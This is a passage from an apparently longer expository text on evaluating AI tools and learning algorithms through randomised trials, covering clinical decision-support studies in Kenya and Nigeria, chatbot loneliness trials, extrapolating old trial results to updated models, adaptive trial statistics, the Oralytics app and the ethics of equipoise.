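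Leaving out the 570 patients whose officers had no assignment does little damage. Leaving out the patients who saw more than one officer is a greater concern. Some of them saw a new officer because of a shift change, but others came back for a review, which may depend on how well the first treatment worked. An intention-to-treat analysis could have counted each patient in the arm of the first officer they saw. The arm of the 254 patients was never in doubt, and the paper's methods section states that such patients stayed in the intention-to-treat analysis, but the flow chart and results show that the researchers excluded them.

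The exclusions probably did not change the conclusion. The trial excluded similar numbers of patients from each arm because they had seen two officers, 130 with AI Consult and 124 without. The researchers lost contact with more patients in the AI arm (61, compared with 29), but if treatment had failed for one in ten of them, that would add only about six failures to the AI arm and three to the other. Still, the whole trial recorded 196 failures, so even a few missing ones can shift an estimate this uncertain.

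#### How many patients would settle it

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. They later attributed its limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than expected, but the rate in the control arm was 2.0%, as planned. The greater problem was their assumption that on-screen advice would halve the failure rate, even though many patients recover whatever the officer does and officers can ignore the advice.

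If the true odds ratio is 0.77, a trial with the same clustering would need roughly 40,000 patients for 80% power. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as hospital admissions and deaths, would take over 100,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team decided not to extend the trial.

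That decision is understandable, but the cost of a welfare trial doesn't make a proxy more trustworthy. Penda's managers might reasonably keep a tool that costs four cents per patient, improves the notes and has shown no clear harm, but they could not claim that it makes patients healthier.

### An earlier study with a more impressive result

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues had already studied AI Consult in 39,849 visits to 15 of the same clinics (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the rest, the software ran in the background without showing them its output. OpenAI funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

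A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about AI Consult, read the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main seven-week period, visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The researchers estimated that the tool would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 visits a year if every Penda clinician had it.

The effect on patients was much less clear. In telephone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI arm were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other arm (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients had no recorded answer, so Korom and colleagues treated this comparison as exploratory.

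The two kinds of outcome also differ greatly in frequency. The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the telephone felt better. Most of these errors did no harm within eight days or did harm that a patient would not notice. For instance, a missed case of high blood pressure may cause no symptoms for years.

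Judging care from clinicians' notes also favours a tool that helps to write them. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI arm and 490 in the other. If two clinicians ask a patient the same questions but only one writes down the answers, a reader will think that clinician took a better history. This may explain why the largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking. It is a weaker explanation for the difference in treatment errors, because both arms had to record prescriptions, but a fuller history can make the same prescription look better justified.

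When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to read the notes, it found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI arm, whereas the physicians found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the larger reduction may be because one language model was marking notes that another had helped to shape.

Patients' own reports have flaws too. People who had received medicines that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Perhaps the first group had wanted antibiotics and were content to get them. A tool that discouraged needless antibiotics could therefore improve patients' care but make them less satisfied.

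### Three verdicts on the same patients in Nigeria

If reading notes is unreliable, researchers can ask someone who has examined the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues did this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a plan, and could revise it after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined the same patient and gave the actual treatment, then assessed both versions of the plan without being told which one the AI had influenced.

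Since every patient had a plan of each kind, the researchers could compare two plans for the same patient instead of relying on two groups being similar on average. But the assisted plan always came second, so some of any improvement might have come from taking another look. Because neither plan determined the patient's treatment, the researchers could assess decisions but not their effects on health.

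After receiving the AI's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients, and they said in 95% of cases that the AI had helped them provide better care. The researchers could check this against the judgement of physicians at the clinics, the judgement of academic physicians who later read the notes for 59 patients, and laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. Staff arranged these tests for patients who had relevant symptoms and agreed to be tested, whether or not either plan had called for a test.

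| Judge and measure | Without AI | Change with AI, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians, plan contains an error (450 patients) | 64% | −0.9 | −4.0 to 2.2 |
| Academic physicians, plan contains an error (59 patients) | 63% | −15.8 | −24.4 to −7.2 |
| On-site physicians, plan contains an error (same 59 patients) | 93% | −3.6 | −13.0 to 5.8 |
| Laboratory tests, wrong treatment for one of three conditions | 7.4% | −0.4 | −1.2 to 0.4 |

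The on-site physicians found that plans made with AI were slightly less likely to leave out a medicine the patient needed (by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%), but included more tests of little use.

The academic physicians saw a substantial improvement, while the on-site physicians saw little or none, and it isn't clear which group was right. The researchers traced much of the disagreement to patients with high blood pressure, for whom the AI often led health workers to change the plan. The academics, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risk better. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them.

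The contrast is also less certain than the table suggests. The researchers chose the 59 patients because the on-site physicians thought the first plan was very harmful or rated the two plans very differently. The two groups' estimates for errors differ by 12 points, but the interval for that difference just includes zero if the estimates are treated as independent. The disagreement is clearer on which plan would do less harm.

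With AI, health workers dropped 31 malaria tests, and the researchers' laboratory tests showed that 30 of these would have been negative. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. About 11% of the patients whom the researchers assessed for anaemia had it, so the AI was not picking out the right people to test. If the researchers had counted only the cases that each plan would have detected, the extra tests would have seemed a small success. They also tested people whom neither plan had selected, so they could see how many cases both plans missed.

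These tests cover only three conditions, in a dry season with little malaria, so they cannot show whether the AI improved care for anything else. But the study shows why Abaluck and colleagues want researchers to assess care in several ways. The tool would have looked like a clear success if the study had used only the health workers' opinions and the academic review.

### When the tool acts on people directly

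A chatbot affects people without a clinician in between, so the chain from algorithm to outcome is shorter, but researchers can still measure an outcome too early in that chain. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik randomly assigned French adults either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days or to carry on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that 12,365 people took part and that those who talked to the AI found the conversations pleasant.

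By the end of the month, however, they were lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and had more symptoms of depression. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. A company that measured only how much people enjoyed each conversation, or how often they returned, would have concluded that the product was helping them.

The trial compares asking people to have these conversations with leaving them alone. People who seek out a chatbot may respond differently from people who talk to one because researchers asked them to. The participants also knew which arm they were in and reported their own feelings, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected. Meals eaten alone and hours spent with friends are useful additional outcomes because they are more concrete than feelings, although participants reported these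 themselves too.

### Rare harms

A trial large enough to estimate an average benefit may be far too small to detect a rare but serious harm. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers judged that AI Consult had caused none of the serious adverse events. But even if none of 4,693 patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,560 (the upper 95% limit is approximately three divided by the number of patients). Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so at that rate about 250 people would be harmed each year.

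Judging whether software caused a death is also difficult, especially when the mistake was an omission. Comparing all serious events in the two arms avoids this judgement but is very imprecise. The AI arm had 14 hospital admissions or deaths and the control arm had 17, which is compatible with anything from a reduction of more than two-thirds to almost a doubling. The paper's abstract describes the tool as "safe", but its discussion rightly warns against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety.

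Near misses are more common than disasters and can show how a disaster might happen. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice with a red alert and considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Its review could not measure how often the tool showed green when something was wrong. In the earlier study, Korom and colleagues examined 12 safety reports and found three in which the AI had failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one about a medicine that was unsafe in early pregnancy. Staff notice and report only some events, so investigators cannot calculate a rate from such reports. They can still use them to decide where to look, and a health service can go on collecting them long after a trial ends.

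### Effects that take time

Fourteen days is long enough to see whether a fever goes away, but too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure. It is also too short to show whether clinicians who rely on an algorithm become less able to work without it, a risk that Agweyu and colleagues raise. Suppose clinicians make mistakes in 20% of cases without the tool and 12% with it, but after two years of using it they make mistakes in 26% of cases when it fails. A trial that measured performance only with the tool switched on would show the improvement but not the loss of skill.

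To detect whether the tool changes clinicians' skills, researchers could switch it off briefly after a year or more, or give both arms the same test cases without it. The control arm is essential because clinicians' skills may also change with experience.

Korom and colleagues found signs that clinicians were learning from the tool rather than losing skill. The share of visits in the AI arm that triggered a red alert on the software's first check fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end, while the share in the other arm stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. But the same software was used to measure their improvement, so they may partly have learned to write notes that it wouldn't flag. The study also lasted only 11 weeks, and a clinician can learn from a tool at first and come to depend on it later.

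Effects on users of AI can also outlast the trial period. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular users of ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week arm than in the one-day arm, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after people could use AI again. By then, people in the two-week arm also felt more competent and independent, although the arms had not differed significantly on either measure at the end of the two weeks.

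The later results are less reliable, because 76% of participants in the two-week arm answered the final survey, compared with only 66% in the one-day arm. If lonely people were more likely to drop out of one arm than the other, the comparison would be biased. Long follow-up gives participants more time to drop out, so researchers need to budget for keeping in touch with both arms.

### People outside the trial

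Some of the people an algorithm affects never appear in the data. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI spent more time with others, and some asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. The people they asked may have enjoyed it or found it a nuisance, but nobody surveyed them.

When an algorithm lengthens consultations in a clinic, the people most likely to be affected are the patients still waiting. Korom and colleagues found that the median consultation took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. An extra 3.4 minutes for each of 20 patients adds up to more than an hour, or about five consultations. A trial that followed only the patients whom a clinician saw would miss anyone who gave up waiting. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both arms, so the delay may not last, but a clinic can check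 for it by counting arrivals and departures as well as consultations.

Antibiotics affect an even wider group, since each unnecessary course helps resistant bacteria to spread. Abaluck and colleagues point out that extra urine tests, even at 50 cents each, may not be worthwhile once patients' time and the antibiotic resistance that could follow are included. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues found that spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with AI Consult, a saving larger than the tool's running cost. But the saving could have come from cheaper drugs rather than fewer courses, and the share of feverish patients who received antibiotics was similar in the two arms. To learn about resistance, researchers would have to count courses of antibiotics and draw on other evidence about how resistance spreads. Comparing infections between the arms would not work, because resistant bacteria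 pass from one arm's patients to the other's.

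## Does the result still hold when the model changes or keeps learning?

In the Kenyan trial, AI Consult ran on GPT-4o. A clinic that installs the tool after reading the results may well run it on a different model, which gives different advice and raises different false alarms. Developers also retrain models on newer records and change the alert thresholds. METR's two trials suggest how much a new version can matter, since the estimated effect of AI on programmers changed from a slowdown to a possible speedup.

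A large trial can take longer than the gap between versions of a model, so researchers may not be able to test each version in a new trial. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) examine what researchers can infer from an old trial about a model it did not include. Other algorithms learn from participants during the trial, which can invalidate the usual confidence intervals.

### What an old trial reveals about a new model

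Suppose software gives hospital patients a risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts clinicians when the score is above 20. After a trial in which some hospitals use the software and others do not, the developer wants to change the threshold. Researchers can run the new version on the trial's records to see which patients it would have flagged. For each kind of patient, they then look for a trial arm in which such patients got the output that the new version would give them. Outcomes for those patients in that arm are evidence about the new version. If no arm matches, the trial provides no evidence about how the new version would affect that kind of patient.

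In this invented example, the control arm supplies the survival rates without an alert for patients who scored above 20.

| Risk score | Share of patients | Survival without alert | Survival with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | 6% | 70% | 80% |
| 20 to 30 | 4% | 85% | 90% |
| 15 to 20 | 4% | 90% | Never observed |
| Below 15 | 86% | 98% | Never observed |

Overall, 95.5% of patients survive in the control arm and 96.3% in the arm with the software. If the developer raises the threshold to 30, patients who score between 20 and 30 no longer trigger an alert. In the control arm, 85% of these patients survive without one. The survival rate is then known for every group, and the overall rate is 96.1%, provided clinicians respond to each alert as they did before.

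If the developer lowers the threshold to 15, the new version flags an extra 4% of patients, whom no arm ever flagged. Their survival with an alert could be anything from 0% to 100%, so overall survival could be anything from 92.7% to 96.7%. Counting death as 0 and survival as 1, these patients alone make the range 0.04 wide:

added width = share of patients with an untried output × (highest possible outcome − lowest possible outcome)

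That range is wide compared with the effect in the trial, where the software raised survival by 0.8 percentage points. It includes a benefit larger than 0.8 points and a harm more than three times that size.

The bottom of the range is also far-fetched, because every patient in a group where 90% survive without an alert would have to die after getting one. Chen and Oberst prove that the range cannot be narrower without further assumptions, but they acknowledge that it is pessimistic. They suggest that researchers might sometimes assume an alert does no harm in itself. In this example, the lowest possible survival rate would then be 96.3%, the same as with the old threshold. But researchers who assumed this would be deciding in favour of more alerts before anyone had tested them, so they would need separate evidence for the assumption.

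### Why clinicians' trust matters

An alert may have less effect if it comes from a model that is often wrong, because clinicians learn to ignore it. Chen and Oberst show why the method has to account for trust, using the example of a trial that flags every patient in one arm and none in the other. If trust made no difference, researchers could use this trial to evaluate any future alert threshold. But clinicians would pay little attention to constant alerts, so researchers would learn almost nothing about a more selective model.

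They therefore let the outcome depend on the patient, the model's output and the model's overall performance, such as its accuracy or false-alarm rate. They then make three assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means for alerts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance never hurts, for a fixed output | The same alert for the same patient does at least as much good when it comes from a better model | Clinicians trust a good model so much that they act on its false alarms |
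| One output is neutral | When there is no alert, clinicians act as they would without the software | Clinicians take the absence of an alert as reassurance |
| Outcomes are bounded | The outcome has a known minimum and maximum | The outcome is a cost with no obvious upper limit |

Under the first assumption, results from a worse model set a minimum for a better one, and results from a better model set a maximum for a worse one. If raising the threshold to 30 reduces false alarms, so that clinicians trust the alerts more, the 80% survival rate among patients who scored above 30 is only a minimum, and overall survival could be anywhere from 96.1% to 97.3%.

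Lowering the threshold to 15 would probably produce more false alarms. In that case, the trial's survival rates for flagged patients are only maximums, and there is no minimum for any of the 14% of patients whom the new version flags. The range for overall survival grows from four points to more than 12 (84.3% to 96.7%), so an apparently small change can leave the old trial of little use.

Trial data can refute the first two assumptions. To test the first, researchers need two models that differ in performance. They compare outcomes between the arms among patients for whom both models give the same output. If patients do worse with the better model, by more than chance would explain, the assumption is false.

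To test the second, they compare patients for whom neither model raises an alert. The control arm counts as a model that never raises an alert, so even a two-arm trial allows this test. In the example, 97.6% of patients who score below 20 should survive in both arms. A lower survival rate in the arm with the software would suggest that clinicians had become less watchful when there was no alert.

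Passing these tests is weaker evidence for the assumption than failing them is against it. A small trial can miss a real difference, and harm to some patients can cancel out a benefit to others. A test on two old models also cannot guarantee that the assumption will hold for the next one.

Chen and Oberst also acknowledge that a single number may not describe performance well enough. Clinicians might, for example, trust a model for adults but not for children. The method assumes that the new model will be used with the same kinds of patients and staff as in the trial. Developers often update a model because its performance has declined. If it declined because patients or their care have changed, the trial's outcomes may be out of date even where the old and new outputs match.

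### Why it helps to try several models at once

Chen and Oberst advise researchers to include several models that perform reasonably well but give different outputs. If the trial had tested thresholds of 15 and 30 alongside the control arm, researchers could later assess a threshold of 20, because every patient it flags would have had an alert in at least one arm. They could also test the first assumption on patients whom both models flagged.

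The disadvantage is that each arm is smaller. Dividing the same number of patients among three arms instead of two raises the variance of each comparison with the control arm by 50%, so the trial needs 50% more patients to keep the same precision.

Chen and Oberst simulated such a trial to show what researchers can learn from one. It had 5,000 patients of four types, ordered from most to least likely to develop a disease. One model flagged only the second type, another flagged the third and fourth, and nobody was flagged in the control arm. Chen and Oberst then assessed two new models. The figures below follow from the survival rates they assumed and leave out sampling error.

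| New model | Accuracy in predicting disease | True survival | Range the trial allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags types 2, 3 and 4 | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| Flags types 1 and 2 | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

The second model is more accurate, but far fewer patients survive with it. It flags the patients most likely to fall ill, whom clinicians may already be watching, so an alert raises their survival by only about 10 points. For the other types of patient, an alert raises survival by at least 50 points. The two ranges do not overlap, so the trial's results would be enough to tell which model is better, even though neither was tested. But real alerts rarely have such large effects, so ranges from a real trial would overlap more often.

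### When the algorithm learns from the participants

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to use a learning algorithm in a trial. In an adaptive experiment, the algorithm uses earlier participants' results to set each new participant's chance of being assigned to each arm. In an adaptive intervention, the algorithm is part of the treatment, as in a health app that learns when to send reminders.

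Changing the odds of assignment during a trial may give more participants the better treatment, or may reduce the number of participants needed. But *On Response-Adaptive Targeting Strategies for Multi-Treatment Experiments* (Yagouti, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2026) notes that researchers have debated its use in clinical trials for years, and cites a 1985 trial in which the method produced arms of extremely unequal size.

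Suppose two treatments each help 50% of people. Ten people try each one, and then the next 80 all get whichever has done better. On average, the abandoned treatment will show a success rate of 41% and the other 51%, although they are equally good. The abandoned treatment did worse at first by chance, and nobody else tries it, so its success rate stays low. Yagouti and colleagues propose a rule that keeps assigning some people to every treatment, even one that the algorithm would otherwise drop.

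In adaptive interventions, the algorithm often pools everyone's results because each participant provides little data. If one person responds well to a reminder on Monday, another becomes more likely to get one on Tuesday. Their data are then no longer independent, even if they never meet, so standard errors that assume independence may be wrong.

For example, suppose an app sends reminders to a random half of its users in week 1. In week 2, it sends them to 90% of users if those with reminders brushed their teeth for longer in week 1 than those without, and to 10% if they did not. The reminders have no effect. Everyone brushes for about 100 seconds in week 1 and 80 seconds in week 2, as enthusiasm fades. An analyst then compares brushing with and without a reminder over both weeks.

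| Chance result in week 1 | Average with reminder | Average without | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders seem to help | 87.1 seconds | 96.7 seconds | −9.5 seconds |
| Reminders seem to do harm | 96.7 seconds | 87.1 seconds | +9.5 seconds |

In the first row, most reminders went out in week 2, when everyone brushed less. Recruiting more people does not help, because week 1 is still a coin toss. A larger trial only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen with several standard algorithms. If researchers repeated the same trial many times, a fixed share would show a clear benefit and another fixed share a clear harm, however many people took part.

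An analyst could correct the estimate in this example by comparing users within each week, or by giving more weight to observations where the algorithm was unlikely to assign the treatment the user received. Neither method fully corrects it if reminders in one week change how people respond the next, because users in the repeated trials would then have received different treatments.

Changing the odds gradually is better because it prevents the problem. The app could send reminders to 50% of users when reminders seem to make no difference, and to slightly more or fewer as the estimated effect moves away from zero. All large trials in this example would then end up near 50%, and the average would be close to 90 seconds with or without a reminder.

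Participants are still not independent when the algorithm changes gradually. In *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022) show that the usual formula can underestimate the standard error because it leaves out the uncertainty in what the algorithm learns. If the true standard error were 25% larger than the calculated one, a 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only about 88% of the time. They provide a corrected formula, the adaptive sandwich estimator, which works even if the algorithm's model of people's behaviour is wrong.

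The correction requires the algorithm's odds to approach fixed values as the number of participants grows. Gazi and colleagues consider it an open problem to find a method that works for a wide range of learning algorithms. The algorithms that still lack a method include ones already in use that combine each person's own data with everyone else's.

### The Oralytics trial

Susan Murphy's group at Harvard faced these problems in Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles each used the app for 70 days, with an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing.

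Twice a day, the algorithm set the probability of sending a prompt, then used it to randomly send or withhold one. The probability depended on the time of day and on the person's recent brushing, prompts and app use. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated its estimates with everyone's data. The probability changed gradually and never reached 0% or 100%, so researchers could always compare prompting with not prompting.

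Everyone in the trial had the algorithm, so the trial can show when a prompt helps, but not whether Oralytics improves dental health compared with ordinary care. The researchers planned a second trial with a control arm to test this, starting in spring 2025.

#### What the researchers monitored

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "algorithm fidelity" for two requirements: the algorithm must not put participants at risk, and it must leave data that researchers can analyse. Too many prompts could annoy people into leaving the trial. If the software failed to save the probability behind each decision, researchers might be unable to estimate the effect of a prompt.

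The team set limits on the number of prompts, which staff checked every day. The software saved the odds, the random numbers and each version of the code. The team also ranked possible faults by severity. Red faults affect participants' experience or the value of the data and need immediate attention. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising its decisions. Green faults only need to be recorded, so that analysts can allow for them.

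They also planned what the software would do when something failed. The table summarises the faults that interfered with the algorithm during the trial.

| Fault | Occasions | Participants affected | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server went down | 2 | 23 and 24 | Phones followed the last schedule they had received |
| The algorithm could not read its database | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 | It sent each prompt with 50% odds |
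| Data on app use were missing or unreadable | 2 | 1 each time | It stored the data but did not learn from them |

The 50% rule serves both parts of algorithm fidelity, because people still get prompts and researchers still know the probability of a prompt. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) traces one of the data faults to recruitment. As more people joined, the algorithm sent more requests for data than another part of the system would accept. An earlier pilot with ten participants may have been too small to reveal the fault.

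The automatic checks missed a fault that staff noticed when they saw that only a few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working correctly, but another program had not waited long enough for the schedules and had sent blank ones to some phones. The team classed this as green, apparently because the fault lay outside the algorithm. The cause made no difference to participants who went without prompts until the next working day, so ranking faults by their effect on people would have been more useful. A separate engineering fault made the data from seven of the 79 participants unusable, a larger loss to the analysis than any fault in the table caused.

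*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of failure in a later trial of MiWaves, an app to help young adults use less cannabis. On the first day, staff removed some people who had joined fraudulently, but the algorithm's list of participants did not change, so some people received decisions meant for others. Developers fixed the fault within a day. The checks did not find an unreasonable number of prompts, or odds outside the permitted range, in either trial.

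#### What the algorithm learned

An algorithm whose estimates change every week can seem to have learned something when it has only followed noise. To test for this, Trella and colleagues took 16 situations and simulated the trial 500 times for each, assuming that prompts made no difference in that situation. They then checked whether the real trial's estimates were unusual compared with the simulated ones.

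The algorithm seemed to have learned that prompts help in the evening for people who had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also seemed to have learned that prompts do not help in the morning for people who were already brushing for about 100 seconds and using the app. A third pattern looked just as promising on a graph, but the simulations often produced it by chance. With 16 situations to examine, one or two of the apparent successes could be chance as well.

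Trella and colleagues also used simulations to check whether pooling everyone's data had been worthwhile. Average brushing was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 seconds when the algorithm learned about each person separately. At the 25th percentile, among people who brushed less, there was almost no difference. The researchers conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but the case seems weak, because the gain of 0.3 seconds is small and pooling makes the data much harder to analyse.

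### Should researchers freeze the model during a trial?

Oralytics updated its estimates every week, but the procedure for updating them stayed the same. Trella and colleagues had good reason to fix it in advance. Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must be replicable, and if researchers adjust the algorithm whenever they see a problem, nobody else can tell exactly what they tested. Gazi and colleagues warn that changing a component during a clinical trial can invalidate the results.

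A trial with a control arm can still be valid if the model changes partway through. Suppose the first version of a model prevents two admissions per 100 patients, and halfway through the trial the researchers replace it with a version that prevents four. If patients are still assigned to the two arms at random, the comparison with the control arm is fair in each half. The overall estimate is three, which is not the effect of either version. Researchers can report each half separately, but those estimates are less precise.

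If researchers replace the first version because its early results look poor, those results will on average understate how well it works, since bad luck makes a switch more likely. Researchers can avoid this bias by switching on a date fixed in advance or in response to evidence from outside the trial.

If a safer version appears during the trial, researchers' response should depend on the evidence that it is safer. If the current version has a specific defect, such as failing to warn about a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy, they should correct it or turn that function off at once and record the date, because protecting participants matters more than a tidy estimate. If the new version only scores higher on a test of accuracy, the case for switching is much weaker, because Chen and Oberst's simulation shows that a more accurate model can do less good. Researchers could then finish the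 trial as planned, or add the new version as another arm and compare it only with people who join the other arms from then on.

Regulators also have to decide how to handle changes to a product after it reaches the market. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA with its application for a device. The plan describes the updates the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each one.

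Such a plan makes updates faster and more predictable, but tests of a model's performance cannot show how an update affects patients. If a device has been through a randomised trial, its manufacturer could add Chen and Oberst's calculation to the plan and run a new trial only if the range of possible outcomes for the updated model included an unacceptable harm.

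## When may people be assigned by chance, and must they agree?

In every trial described so far, chance decided something that could affect people, such as whether a doctor saw an alert or a mother got a phone call. Some participants had agreed to be assigned by chance, while others never knew they had been.

The usual justification for assigning people by chance is equipoise, which is real uncertainty among informed people about which arm is better for participants. *The ethics of clinical trials* explains the worry that someone who joins a trial may get the treatment that turns out to be worse, even though the better one was available outside the trial. If nobody knows beforehand which is better, assignment by chance deprives no one of a known advantage.

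### Whose uncertainty counts?

One possible rule is that the doctor who enrols a patient must be undecided about which treatment is better. In *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, Binik, Weijer and colleagues (2011) explain that few trials could start under this rule, and fewer could finish. Researchers run a trial because early results look promising, so many doctors already favour the new treatment.

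The philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed a different standard, clinical equipoise, which requires honest disagreement within the expert community about which treatment is better. A doctor who prefers one treatment may still enrol patients if well-informed colleagues prefer the other. Under a separate rule to protect individual patients, doctors may not enrol a patient if they judge, on evidence likely to convince their colleagues, that doing so would be medically irresponsible.

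By this standard, an ethics committee has to ask whether experts who had seen all the evidence would still disagree about an algorithm. A developer's confidence or one clinician's doubts are not enough to decide whether a trial is justified. The question is harder to answer outside medicine. Judges and defence lawyers, for example, might agree on what a risk score does and still disagree about how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime. A trial can reduce disagreement about an algorithm's effects, but not about which trade-offs are acceptable.

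Some critics reject equipoise altogether. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argue that it rests on confusing research with care, because researchers aim to gain knowledge, while doctors aim to help the patient. Defenders reply that doctors keep their duties to patients when they begin a study.

That reply hardly applies to a trial that randomises schools or an engineer's software, where no doctor may be involved. Binik and colleagues therefore base equipoise on trust between the state and research participants. Citizens contribute to a public good, and in return the state protects them through ethics committees. This argument works best for volunteers. People who don't know they are in a trial have not trusted anyone, but they need more protection because they cannot refuse or leave. The argument is weakest for a private company's experiments, which a state-backed committee may never review.

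### Does high accuracy end the uncertainty?

Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, give several reasons why it usually does not. Many studies compare software with clinicians who see only an image, without the patient's history or other tests, and the median study has only four clinicians. In practice, the software would advise clinicians rather than compete with them. Results may also not hold in a clinic. One system for diagnosing childhood cataracts did well on past data but was less accurate than senior consultants in a later randomised trial.

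Additional diagnoses may not help, even when they are correct. When software helps doctors find more polyps in the bowel, the extra ones are mostly small. Their importance for preventing cancer is debatable, and removing them carries risks. Advice from software can also affect users differently. Genin and Grote cite a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which less experienced clinicians benefited from AI support. Experienced clinicians who were already confident did worse with it, because the software tended to mislead them on the rare occasions when they changed their minds.

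Evidence that an algorithm is accurate can end equipoise when all the consequences of a correct answer are already known. If software only corrects an arithmetic mistake in drug doses, no hospital needs to leave the mistake in place for a control group. With most prediction models, the effect of a correct prediction on the patient is less certain, so experts can accept the accuracy figures and still disagree about whether to use the model.

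Equipoise also requires acceptable care in the control arm. In a 2020 trial of polyp detection, Wang and colleagues built a sham system to hide from doctors whether they had AI support. It drew boxes around bubbles, faeces and wrinkles, and a senior colleague pointed these out with a laser. Genin and Grote object that this exposed patients to needless risk and exaggerated the benefit of the real system, since it compared assisted doctors with distracted ones. They suggest having a human expert in another room generate the control arm's alerts. That would compare AI with human help, so the trial would need a third arm to compare AI with no help.

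Who gets into the trial also matters. When Google tested eye-screening software in 11 Thai clinics, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, often because of poor lighting, and patients had to come back another day. That study was not randomised, but in a randomised trial the same fault could leave patients of well-equipped clinics over-represented in the AI arm. *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, a study of investigators who had run trials of AI eye screening, found that they agreed the usual principles apply but were unsure about fair selection, the balance of benefit and risk, and consent. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, a panel of experts agreed that many of these concerns are long-standing problems of clinical research.

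### Withholding a scarce service

When there isn't enough of a service for everyone, some people will go without whether or not anyone runs a trial. Collins, in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, points out that pilots and gradual launches also leave people waiting, and that a trial at least shows whether they missed anything. Binik and colleagues are more sceptical of trials that promise the control arm the service later, and ask why delaying a service would be acceptable if withholding it is wrong.

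These positions are compatible. If a county can train staff in only one office a month, drawing lots for the order deprives no one. If it could train staff in every office now, only equipoise could justify the delay.

#### The rental-assistance trial in Allegheny County

A trial planned in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a harder case. The county pays rent debts for tenants who face eviction and can help about 100 a month. It serves tenants in the order they apply, and many are evicted while they wait. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues report in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) that about 75 people in each group of tenants facing eviction become homeless within a year, and that about 50 of them never apply for help.

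The researchers built a model that picks the 100 tenants at greatest risk of homelessness, whether or not they have applied for rental assistance. On average, about 20 of the 100 became homeless, compared with three of the 100 tenants who had waited longest since a court allowed their eviction. Choosing tenants by waiting time is a rough stand-in for the current system. In September 2022, the researchers made a list but did not let it affect payments. Of the 100 people on it, 22 used homelessness services within a year, and only 12 received rental assistance.

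In the basic design, the researchers would draw up one list with the current system and another with the model, then pay a random share of the people on each. Comparing the unpaid groups would show which list has people at greater risk. Comparing paid with unpaid people would show whether the money keeps them housed. The ethical difficulty is that some tenants who applied and would otherwise have been paid would get nothing.

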